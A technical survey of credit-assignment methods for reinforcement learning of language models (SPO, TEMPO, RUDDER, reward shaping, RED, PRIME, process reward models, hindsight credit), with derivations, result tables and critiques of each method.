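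With RhoMath 1.1B and nine continuations per segment boundary, SPO-chain scored 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% for Guo and colleagues' own GRPO run. Segments with two uncertain tokens did slightly better than segments with five, while segments with 100 did much worse. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain used far fewer restart points than VinePPO and performed about as well.

Restarts account for only part of SPO-chain's gain, because the method also uses a mask to update only the uncertain tokens. Adding this mask to GRPO, without finer credit assignment, raised its score from 45.7% to 53.6%. SPO-chain without the mask scored 55.0%, so either change alone gave most of the improvement. The mask also biases the gradient. Whether a token is included depends on which token the model chose, so subtracting a baseline changes the expected gradient.

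### Trees

VinePPO and SPO-chain use continuations only to estimate values, while SPO-tree, the version of SPO for longer answers, also trains on them. The model writes six versions of the first segment, six continuations of each, and six endings for each of the resulting 36 prefixes, giving 216 answers. The value after a segment is the average value of its six continuations, and the segment's credit is this value minus the average for all six segments that start from the same point. Because answers share segments, the model also generates less text. With two levels of 600-token segments, 216 answers of 2,000 tokens take 198,000 tokens instead of 432,000.

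The estimates are most precise near the start. Each first segment's value is based on 36 answers and each second segment's on six, while each ending has only its own reward. But the 36 answers are not independent, because they share only six second segments. If the second segment largely decides the outcome, the 36 answers give an estimate little better than six independent samples would.

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with context lengths of up to 4,000 tokens and tested it on 500 MATH problems.

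| Context length in the test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | SPO-tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8, or four problems, when the model has enough tokens to finish its answers. The model apparently learned more about reaching answers in fewer tokens than about solving new problems. Guo and colleagues attribute this to more precise credit. But GRPO ran without the mask that had helped it on GSM8K, and SPO-tree gives separate credit only to the first two segments. Everything after token 1,200 is in the final segment and gets uniform credit, which is about 70% of an answer that fills the 4,000-token context.

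Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoid extra sampling altogether. Their method, TEMPO, merges the answers in an ordinary GRPO group wherever they begin with the same tokens. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the answers that share it. Before division by the group's standard deviation, the credit is

(R − group average) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

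The last two terms cancel except where answers diverge. These are the values a table would hold, with the same weakness. If eight answers, four of them correct, all diverge at one early token, then in a correct answer that token gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and every other token gets 0.5. Once an answer has separated from the rest, TEMPO can't distinguish a sign error from the step that corrects it. Long answers usually share only their openings, so the extra credit goes mainly to early tokens.

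TEMPO nevertheless beat GRPO on all six mathematical and medical benchmarks with both models tested. On MATH, it scored 87.0% against GRPO's 82.4% with Qwen3-1.7B, and 91.0% against 87.6% with Qwen3-4B. Gains of this size are surprising because the credit changes at only a few tokens per answer. Doubling the credit at the same tokens in GRPO, without using the tree's values, would show whether those values matter.

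Other methods create the branches deliberately, so they can compare alternatives deeper in an answer. Tran and colleagues write that TreeRL branches at tokens where the model is uncertain, and that TreeRPO samples several versions of each step and compares their expected rewards. Both need a special sampling procedure.

### Replay noise

Feeding a prefix back to the model restores the text but not the exact numerical state. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. Re-feeding the text recomputes these results in larger blocks and alongside different requests, so the GPU adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. This slightly shifts the token probabilities, which can change a sampled token, and the rest of the continuation may then differ.

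Matteson (2026) measured the effect on GSM8K in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*. He selected tokens where the model's first and second choices had similar probabilities, and estimated each token's credit by comparing continuations from the chosen token with continuations from the best alternative. He did this three times with the same random seeds, twice from the original cache and once from re-fed text. The table shows how often the credit changed between positive, zero and negative relative to the first pass, among tokens with nonzero credit in at least one pass.

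| Model and continuations per alternative | Re-fed text (%) | Repeat from the cache (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 33.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 35.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 35.4 | 9.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6 | 20.8 |

Re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points across all configurations tested, or 7 to 21 when counting only tokens with nonzero credit in the first pass. Most changes were to or from zero, and at most 6.2% of tokens switched sign. The average shift in credit was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

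This matters little for training, because VinePPO samples its continuations at random anyway, and exchanging one for another does not make its estimates less accurate on average. With four continuations for each alternative, the standard error of the credit can already be 0.35. Replay noise matters more when a researcher wants to identify individual tokens. Matteson selected the tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The sets selected from the cache and from re-fed text shared between 34% and 90% of their combined tokens, compared with 63% to 96% for two passes from the cache.

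Matteson recommends batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all three passes gave identical results at all 395 tokens tested. Where they are unavailable, he recommends continuing from the original cache. In either case, researchers should repeat the measurement under identical conditions and report how often the results disagree, which takes only one extra batch. Matteson discloses that he develops a tool for saving model states, but the fix he prefers is someone else's. His experiments cover one type of problem and one inference engine, and he did not repeat the re-fed pass to measure how much its results vary.

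### Tools and external environments

When an agent uses tools, the text is only part of the state. Suppose a coding agent deletes a configuration file at turn 3, and a trainer later restarts it from turn 10 by feeding the transcript back with a fresh copy of the project. The transcript shows that the file was deleted, but the fresh copy still contains it. The success rate of the continuations then estimates the chance of success from a state that never occurred, and sampling more continuations does not correct the error.

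Zhang therefore asks researchers to report whether they only fed the text back, resumed the model's exact internal state or restored the external environment, and which random seeds they restored. If the environment isn't restored, a text record may not be enough to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. A sandbox snapshot can restore files and running programs, but it can't rewind a live website or recall an email.

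The sampling requirements are also higher. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. Sampling nine continuations from the start of every turn would mean restoring an environment 576 times and generating about 38 million tokens to assign credit within one episode.

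## Reward redistribution and RUDDER

Restarting a model from many prefixes locates the important steps but requires generating a lot of extra text. Reward redistribution uses only the episodes the trainer already has. A network learns to predict an episode's return, and each step then receives an immediate reward equal to the change it made in the prediction. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind for games and small simulated tasks.

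"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" introduces the problem with a watchmaker deciding whether repairing a certain brand of watch is profitable. The watchmaker knows the sale price, but must pay for the repair now and for delivery later, and the delivery cost varies with the weather. If the watchmaker adds the average delivery cost to the accounts at the time of the repair, the expected future cost is zero, and averaging the immediate costs is enough to make the decision. The watchmaker can also use records of past deliveries to work out how much of each bill came from bad weather, which is unrelated to the brand.

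### Return-equivalence and zero future reward

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies. Moving reward from one step of an episode to another, without changing the total, produces a return-equivalent process.

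This leaves a lot of freedom, since even spreading the reward evenly over all steps would qualify. RUDDER aims for the redistribution in which the expected future reward is zero: after any action, the rewards still to come average zero. The value of an action is then just the average of its immediate reward, which is easy to estimate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, when the original reward comes only at the end, this condition holds exactly if the expected redistributed reward is

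E[rₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here Q is the action value under the original, delayed reward. The first action has no predecessor and receives Q(s₀, a₀) in full.

In most environments this difference includes luck, because the environment chooses the next state between the two actions. It splits into

[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] + A(sₜ, aₜ)

The bracketed term is the effect of chance in the transition. It doesn't depend on the new action, so it doesn't change how actions compare. In text generation, the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix, so the bracketed term is zero and the optimal redistributed reward equals the advantage. In the four-step example, the steps receive 0.5, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.7, which add up to the reward of 1. The 0.5 is the value of the prompt, and the other numbers are the changes in value.

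The Q values are specific to one policy. As training changes that policy, the redistribution stops being optimal and the network has to learn a new one, but the optimal policies stay the same.

### Predicting the return and splitting the prediction

RUDDER's predictor g is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes an episode one step at a time, carries a memory forward, and learns to predict the whole episode's return. Contribution analysis then divides the prediction among the steps. The simplest way is to have the LSTM predict the return after every step and credit each step with the change from the previous prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a network's output back to its inputs. They prefer differences because the other two methods use information from later in the episode,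 which can make the rewards noisier.

A predictor that receives complete states can assign credit to the wrong step. Suppose an agent must pick up a key early to open a door at the end, and every state records whether it has the key. The last state is then enough to predict the return, so the network doesn't need to store the moment when the agent took the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. They solve it by feeding the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only at the step where the agent takes it, so the LSTM has to store that event, and its prediction rises at that step.

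The contributions add up to the predicted return, which may differ from the actual one. RUDDER pays the difference as a correction at the end of the episode:

correction = actual return − sum of the contributions

If the LSTM distributes a reward of 0.8 over an episode that earns 1, a correction at the end adds the remaining 0.2. This keeps the new process return-equivalent to the old one, however bad the predictions are. An untrained LSTM that always predicts zero leaves the whole reward in the correction, so the agent still faces the original delayed-reward problem. A bad LSTM can also assign rewards to irrelevant events, which the correction cancels in the total but not at the individual steps.

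### Delayed-reward tasks and Atari

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed small tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In The Choice, the first action determines a small bonus, and later random events add large positive or negative amounts to the return. Monte Carlo learning has to average these amounts out over many episodes, but RUDDER's LSTM can attribute them to the random events. In Trace-Back, only the first two moves matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed.

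| Task | Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces | Best shaping method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice | 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 | not tested |
| The Choice | 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 | not tested |
| Trace-Back | 6 | 996 | not tested | 14,720 | 4,036 |
| Trace-Back | 20 | 1,049 | not tested | 186,874 | 35,852 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly grew with the delay, while every other method slowed down. The largest gaps are with bootstrapping methods, which pass information about the reward back step by step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo learning would solve Trace-Back very quickly, but they left it out because the task tests how methods pass information back. Group baselines and PPO at λ = 1 also avoid step-by-step propagation because they use the observed outcome directly. The Choice task is a more relevant comparison for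 language models because its difficulty comes from variance.

The researchers then ran PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, with three random seeds for each. RUDDER had the higher average score during training in 32 games and the higher final score in 29. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still have the higher final score in 29 or more games about a quarter of the time. Its advantage was clearer in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, which are the first four in this table of final scores.

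| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 |

In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen, which the game does not reward. In Hero, RUDDER gave spurious rewards, and in Qbert the LSTM overfitted to the first levels.

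The Atari version has a safeguard against bad predictions. It mixes advantages computed from the original and the redistributed rewards, and ignores the redistributed ones when the LSTM's error at the end of a sequence exceeds a fifth of the maximum possible error. This resembles later methods that switch between a critic and a group average. However, the safeguard checks only the final prediction, so it can miss cases where the LSTM predicts the total reward correctly but divides it badly among the steps.

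### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping is an older way to give an agent earlier feedback. The designer keeps the original reward and adds another for apparent progress, which can change which behaviour earns the most. For example, if an agent earns 0.1 for every step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn more by walking back and forth than by reaching it.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the condition that prevents this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The added reward must be the change in some function Φ of the state, called a potential:

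F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step away from the goal then subtracts as much reward as a step towards it adds, and a loop adds no net reward (without discounting). Any potential preserves the optimal policy, even if it measures progress badly. The condition is also necessary, in the sense that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that violate this condition.

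The proof for text is short. Without discounting, the added rewards along an answer cancel except for the first and last potentials, so the total reward becomes

R + Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt)

Φ(prompt) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it can't change which answer is best. Φ(finished answer) must also be the same for every answer, and is usually set to zero. If it is instead a quality score that varies between answers, training optimises the sum of that score and the verifier's reward. Redistributing or shaping a single final reward therefore preserves the optimal policy if it changes each answer's total reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same amount, so the exact policy gradient does not change either.

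Arjona-Medina and colleagues distinguish redistribution from shaping because shaping keeps the original delayed reward and an ordinary potential depends on states but not on actions. Neither difference matters in text. The next prefix contains the action, so a potential over prefixes can credit individual tokens. If the potential Φ is the exact value of every unfinished prefix and zero for finished answers, the last token receives R − V(sₜ) and every other token receives the change in value it causes. These rewards are the same as the optimal redistributed rewards, except that they leave out the constant for the prompt.

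### From redistributed rewards to TD errors

Let g(t) be any prediction of the final reward from the prefix sₜ, and let g equal R for the finished answer. RUDDER's correction guarantees this match at the end. The token written after prefix sₜ receives

rₜ = g(t+1) − g(t)

Policy-gradient methods usually credit a token with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The intermediate predictions cancel in this sum:

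rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … = R − g(t)

Since g(t) depends only on the prefix, it is a baseline, and the credit is the same as PPO's at λ = 1 with g as the critic. If each token receives only its own rₜ, the credit is the TD error of g, which is the same as PPO's at λ = 0. Redistribution therefore adds no option beyond those PPO already has by choosing λ from 0 to 1.

On Atari, RUDDER added memory that PPO lacked. PPO's networks saw four frames at a time, while RUDDER's LSTM read sequences of about 500 steps and could remember an event that was no longer on the screen. A language-model critic already reads the whole prefix at every position. Each new token is also the difference between two consecutive prefixes, so the critic already receives the kind of difference input that RUDDER has to construct.

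Arjona-Medina and colleagues agree that their LSTM is a value function of the sequence so far, but argue that it helps before its predictions are accurate enough to serve as values. RUDDER solved the task The Choice while the LSTM's predictions early in the episode still had large errors. The LSTM had first learned from the ends of episodes, where the return is easier to predict, and this led it to store the key events from the beginning. Consecutive predictions also share most of their memory, so their errors partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Both effects could help a critic for text, but PPO's critic also shares memory between consecutive predictions and still gave almost no indication of which steps mattered.

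### What scores an unfinished answer?

A verifier cannot serve as g because it scores only finished answers. If it counts unfinished text as wrong, g is zero until the end and the last token receives the whole reward, as before. The 2024 methods that brought redistribution to language models avoided this problem because they used human preferences, for which a reward model was already available.

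Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, applied the reward model to every prefix and rewarded each token with the resulting change in score. This is RUDDER's difference method without training a separate predictor. The token rewards add up to the score of the answer minus the score of the bare prompt, as the paper's derivation shows, although its introduction describes them as adding up to the original score. The discrepancy is harmless because it depends only on the prompt. The new reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, because in text the current prefix contains the previous one. Li and colleagues call it non-Markov because it involves the previous prefix.

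RED's effect in PPO depends on how well the critic has learned. The critic now predicts redistributed rewards, whose expected sum from a prefix is V(sₜ) − g(t). If it has learned this exactly, the TD error is

g(t+1) − g(t) + [V(sₜ₊₁) − g(t+1)] − [V(sₜ) − g(t)] = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Once the critic is accurate, the reward model's scores cancel and PPO assigns the same credit as it would without RED, so any benefit must come earlier. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for methods that learn action values, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as starting the values at that potential. RED therefore resembles starting the critic from the reward model, and that way of starting the critic contributed to PPO's collapse on long answers.

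Li and colleagues trained models on Nectar, a set of questions with ranked answers. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those the same models gave before reinforcement learning, and the last two columns give the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

| Base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, PPO with RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
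| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward model's score on all three models. GPT-4's preference improved greatly on the oldest model but hardly changed on the two newer ones, where RED increased wins and losses by similar amounts. RED still improved results when the researchers added random noise as large as the variation in the token rewards, while keeping each answer's total reward fixed. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that the gain did not depend on precise credit. They expect little benefit on mathematics and code without specialised data, because RED cannot accurately reward reasoning steps.

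### Attention-based credit

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the reward model in a different way. When it scores a finished answer, its last layer gives each token an attention weight, which measures how strongly that token's representation feeds into the score. Attention-based credit averages these weights over the layer's attention heads, rescales them to add up to 1, and pays each token its share of the score:

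rₜ = αₜ × (score of the finished answer)

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign. In the correct four-step answer, the sign error would earn a positive reward, which would increase with the attention it received.

Return-equivalence partly supports Chan and colleagues' claim that the method preserves the optimal policy, because the tokens' shares add up to the original score. Their own argument is that the method is potential-based, with a potential equal to the final score multiplied by the attention on the tokens so far. Ng's theorem does not cover this potential, because the ending of the answer affects both the score and the attention weights, so the potential is not a function of the prefix alone.

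That argument applies to the total reward of an answer, while PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward. Leaving out the earlier rewards is normally harmless because the current token cannot affect them. Here it can, because the token affects both the final score and how attention divides that score. Suppose one token leads to a score of 1, with 20% of the attention on itself and later tokens, and another leads to a score of 0.5, with 80% of the attention on itself and later tokens. Their credits at λ = 1 are 0.2 and 0.4, so training favours the worse token. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if the expected reward at each step depends only on the sequence so far. Differences between prefix scores meet this condition, but attention-based shares of the final score do not, because they depend on the whole answer.

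Chan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO and with spreading the score evenly over the answer. The figures are average rewards during training.

| Task | PPO | Even spreading | Attention-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved about 86% of the gain without using any information about which tokens mattered. This is probably because PPO's usual λ of 0.95 gives distant rewards almost no weight, and spreading the reward moves some of it closer to the earlier tokens. At λ = 1 this benefit disappears, and spreading the reward evenly just weights each token by the share of the answer that remains. These weights equal the position weights of GRPO-λ at λ = 1, divided by the length of the answer.

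Li and colleagues found that attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO on Nectar with both LLaMA models. With verifiable rewards, there is no reward model to take attention from. Chan and colleagues tested the attention of the model that writes the answers, but on film reviews this was only slightly better than spreading the reward evenly.

### Implicit process rewards

A verifier's verdicts can train a network that scores prefixes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) does this with two language models, a fixed reference π_ref and a trained copy π_φ. The score of a whole answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two, multiplied by a constant β:

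r(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

One way to train the copy is to use r(y) as the input to a classifier that predicts whether the answer is correct. The score r(y) splits into one term per token, and each term serves as that token's reward, called an implicit process reward.

The sum of these terms up to a prefix plays the part of g. If one averages π_φ(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's continuations of a prefix, the reference probabilities of each continuation cancel. The probabilities that π_φ gives to the continuations add up to 1, and only the ratio for the prefix remains. Therefore

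g(t) = β log E_ref[ exp(r(y)/β) | sₜ ]

Training on finished answers therefore also produces a score for every unfinished one. Unlike the value V, this score averages over the reference model's continuations rather than the current policy's, and it gives more weight to those with higher scores. If half the continuations score 1 and half score −1, the ordinary average is 0, but this formula gives 0.66 with β = 0.5.

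The ratio also limits the credit for predictable tokens. A token with 99% probability under the reference model cannot become more than about 1% more likely, so its reward is at most 0.01β. Penalties have no such limit, since π_φ can give the same token a probability near zero. Adding automatically generated step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset did not improve the model.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. After each batch, PRIME updates π_φ with the verifier's verdicts on the policy's latest answers, so the reward model keeps up with the policy without step labels. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved the average score across several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% compared with the supervised fine-tuned model. That gain includes any improvement from the verifier's reward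 alone, so it does not isolate the benefit of finer credit assignment.

PRIME adds the process rewards to the verifier's reward R, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, and subtracts a leave-one-out baseline. This breaks return-equivalence because the total for an answer changes by r(y), which varies between answers to the same prompt. A correct answer can score below another correct one because π_φ gives it a lower r(y), and if π_φ's error is large enough, a wrong answer can score above a correct one. Distributing r(y) along the answer and adding the correction R − r(y) at the end would restore the verifier's objective.

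*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only with binary outcomes. Its own method for agents learns from pairs of episodes, one better than the other. It computes a log-ratio for each action, using the previous policy as the reference.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the training data are labeled with the position of the first wrong step. The model learns to give high probability to "correct" at every earlier step and to "incorrect" at that one. Later steps have no labels because it is unclear what would make a step correct once the reasoning has gone wrong.

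These labels can come from human annotators or from restarts, where the developer samples continuations from the end of each step. The step's label is the share of continuations that succeed, or "correct" if at least one does. Binary search needs fewer restarts because it tests the middle of the answer first, then moves to the later half if any continuation succeeds and to the earlier half if none does. This finds the first error only if the model cannot recover from it. *FreePRM* (2025) avoids restarts by provisionally labelling every step correct if the answer is correct and incorrect if the answer is wrong. To allow for mistakes in these labels, its model can also assign probability to a third, undecided class.

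The four-step example shows how much the labels differ. The fourth column gives the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds.

| Step | Value after the step | First-error label | Chance that restarts mark it correct | Outcome-based label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.5 | correct | 99.6% | correct |
| 2. Finds the substitution | 0.9 | correct | over 99.9% | correct |
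| 3. Makes a sign error | 0.3 | incorrect | 94% | correct |
| 4. Repairs it and finishes | 1 | none | 100% | correct |

If a step counts as correct whenever at least one continuation succeeds, the step with the sign error is almost always labeled correct, because the model can often repair the error. The share of continuations that succeed, 0.3, is a more informative label because it estimates the model's chance of success from that step. A process reward model trained on these shares is a critic for the model that wrote the continuations, so it becomes outdated as the policy improves. A model trained on first-error labels instead predicts whether the reasoning so far is valid, and a valid derivation can still have little chance of success.

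With either kind of model, if the trainer rewards each step with the value after it, a policy can increase its total reward by adding useless steps. In the example, the four steps receive 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 1 = 2.7, and a useless extra step after the substitution would add another 0.9. If the trainer instead rewards each step with the change in value, the extra step adds nothing.

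## Hindsight credit assignment

The methods so far estimate how much reward will follow an action. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) instead estimated how likely it is that the program took an action, given what happened later. If this probability is higher than the one the policy gave the action at the time, the action helped to produce the outcome, and if the two are equal, the action was irrelevant.

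Suppose an agent leaves a room by the left or the right door with equal probability, and 80% of the episodes that later reach the garden began with the left door. The hindsight probability of going left is then 0.8, and dividing it by the policy's probability of 0.5 gives 1.6. By Bayes' rule, the agent is therefore 1.6 times as likely to reach the garden after going left as it is on average.

### Conditioning on a state or on a return

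The hindsight distribution h(a | s, s′) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) = P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)

Each later reward counts towards an action in proportion to this ratio. Leaving out the immediate reward, the advantage of action a is

A(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ ( h(a | s, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | s) − 1 ) rₜ₊ₖ ]

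The average includes every episode that passes through s, whichever action the agent took there, so one episode can update the estimates for every action. If the garden contains a reward of 10, each episode that reaches the garden credits the left door with +6 and the right door with −6, whichever door the agent used. Rewards that the action did not affect have a ratio of 1 and contribute nothing.

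The second form conditions on the return Z. If h(a | s, Z) is the probability of the action given the return that followed, then

A(s, a) = E[ ( 1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z) ) Z ]

This average includes only episodes that took action a, so the ratio is inverted. The subtracted term, Zπ/h, acts as a baseline. It depends on both the action and the outcome, which violates the independence condition for baselines. But if every action can lead to every return, the term's average after each action is V(s), so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

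In both forms, a classifier learns h by predicting which action the agent took. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than modelling the environment because there are usually far fewer actions than states.

"Hindsight Credit Assignment" tested the idea on three small tasks, averaging results over 100 runs. In the Shortcut task, an agent in any state of a chain can jump directly to the goal or step to the next state. Every route ends in the same place, so an episode that takes the long route still provides evidence about the jump. An agent using state-conditional credit found the shortcut faster than one using an ordinary policy gradient, and its advantage estimates stayed more accurate when the policy rarely jumped.

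In Delayed Effect, the first choice decides the final reward, while the states in between look alike and give random rewards. State-conditional credit performed best under this noise. Return-conditional credit did about as well as the ordinary policy gradient because the return includes the noise. In the third task, two actions lead to two states with overlapping rewards, and each action sometimes leads to the other's state. Both forms improved on the policy gradient, but only the return-conditional form still did so when the agent could not tell the two states apart.

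The Shortcut task depends on routes that rejoin, and the Delayed Effect task depends on intermediate rewards unrelated to the choice, but text generation with a single final reward has neither of these features.

### Difficulties with neural networks

*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) found that state-conditional credit with neural networks learned almost nothing on Atari games, and identified three causes. The hindsight classifier learned slowly, and the policy could not improve until the classifier had learned. The updates had high variance because they lacked a value baseline. Finally, when returns were negative, a poorly trained classifier could make the policy collapse onto a single action. If the classifier's predictions do not depend on the future, a positive return pulls the policy towards those predictions,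 while a negative return pushes all the probability onto the action that the classifier rates least likely.

Their version starts the classifier from the policy's own probabilities, so it only has to learn how knowing the future changes them. It also replaces the rewards with a critic's TD errors. A variant caps the hindsight probability at three times the policy's. Over 32 games, with three runs each, the new method beat A2C, a standard actor-critic method, on 10, matched it on 8 and did worse on 12. On the other two, the new method never did better than random play.

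The classifier gave almost all the credit to actions shortly before a reward. On the game StarGunner, A2C with advantages cut off after five steps did as well as the new method. On BeamRider, the new method beat every cutoff tried, so it had apparently learned more than a simple cutoff. But it still credited the agent for staying still just before a hit. The later state included the ship's position, so any action that kept the ship there looked relevant, whether or not it contributed to the hit.

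Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, reached a similar diagnosis on small tasks, where he estimated the hindsight distribution with a table of probabilities instead of a network. The distribution depends on the policy, so it changes with every policy update, and the estimate lagged behind. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could make the estimate worse. With the exact distribution, the method significantly outperformed the baseline on all his tasks.

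In the return-conditional form, computing the ratio by dividing the two probabilities can make training unstable. Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) found this in *Hindsight-DICE* when they used the form in PPO on a small grid where the agent collects diamonds, avoids fire and receives the total reward only at the end. Their alternative, H-DICE, estimates the ratio by solving an optimisation problem with a technique from off-policy evaluation. They report both ratios for a square where moving left leads into fire and moving right leads to a diamond. The last two columns of the table show the advantages calculated from those ratios.

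| Action and return | Policy probability | Hindsight probability | Direct ratio π/h | H-DICE ratio | Credit, direct | Credit, H-DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, −100 | 0.002 | 0.349 | 0.006 | 0.139 | −99 | −86 |
| Left, 69 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.015 | +68 | +68 |
| Right, −100 | 0.845 | 0.210 | 4.019 | 0.139 | +302 | −86 |
| Right, 69 | 0.845 | 0.434 | 1.949 | 0.014 | −65 | +68 |

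The direct ratios penalise the agent for collecting the diamond in a good episode. The hindsight model is probably inaccurate. A policy's probability for an action must equal the average of its hindsight probabilities over all returns, but the hindsight probabilities here, 0.210 and 0.434, are both far below the policy's 0.845. H-DICE avoids the extreme numbers, but at this square it gives left and right the same credit for the same return, which amounts to uniform credit with almost no baseline.

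In tests with three runs per method, H-DICE nevertheless learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO on the grids, a simulated moon landing and two of four simulated-robot tasks. It did about as well as PPO on the other two. If the other states resemble this one, the gains do not come from precise credit. Nearly constant ratios across states would also explain why training the auxiliary models up to 50 times less often hardly affected the results, since such ratios do not go out of date. Velu and colleagues expect H-DICE to struggle when returns are only 0 or 1, because the returns used to train the hindsight model then vary too little.

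### Later prefixes reveal every earlier token

State-conditional credit fails for text even with a perfect classifier. Every later prefix contains the token written at position t, so the hindsight probability of that token is 1 and that of every alternative is 0. Substituting these into the gradient, with a single final reward R, gives

Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) · h(a | sₜ, s′) / π(a | sₜ) · R = R ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

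This is REINFORCE without a baseline. The ratio for the written token is 1/π, so it depends only on the token's probability. An irrelevant word sampled with 1% probability gets a ratio of 100.

In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in general that state-conditional credit is identical to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads deterministically to a different state. In their simulated tree, the variance was as high as REINFORCE's when no branches overlapped, and it fell as more branches shared states. The repair by Alipov and colleagues does not help in text either, because an exact classifier for text always gives all the credit to the action taken, and they note that their method reduces to A2C in that case.

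Meulemans and colleagues' own method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), conditions on the rewarding outcome instead of the state. For an outcome u, the contribution of an action is

w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The gradient is unbiased if the outcome description u contains everything needed to predict the reward. For problems with one final reward and one decision to improve, a description with less information about earlier actions provably never gives a higher variance, so the reward itself is the best choice and the full state is the worst. In a task where the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door, COCOA kept performing well as the distance grew, while state-conditional credit got worse.

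COCOA's main formula sums the contributions of all possible actions, which is feasible for a few actions but not for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Meulemans and colleagues note that independently sampled actions can replace the sum. Independence matters because the token the model wrote also affects whether the answer earns the reward.

### The ratio for a reward of 0 or 1

With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, the only outcome worth conditioning on is success. Let s′ be the prefix after token a. Then

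h(a | s, R = 1) / π(a | s) = P(R = 1 | s, a) / P(R = 1 | s) = V(s′) / V(s)

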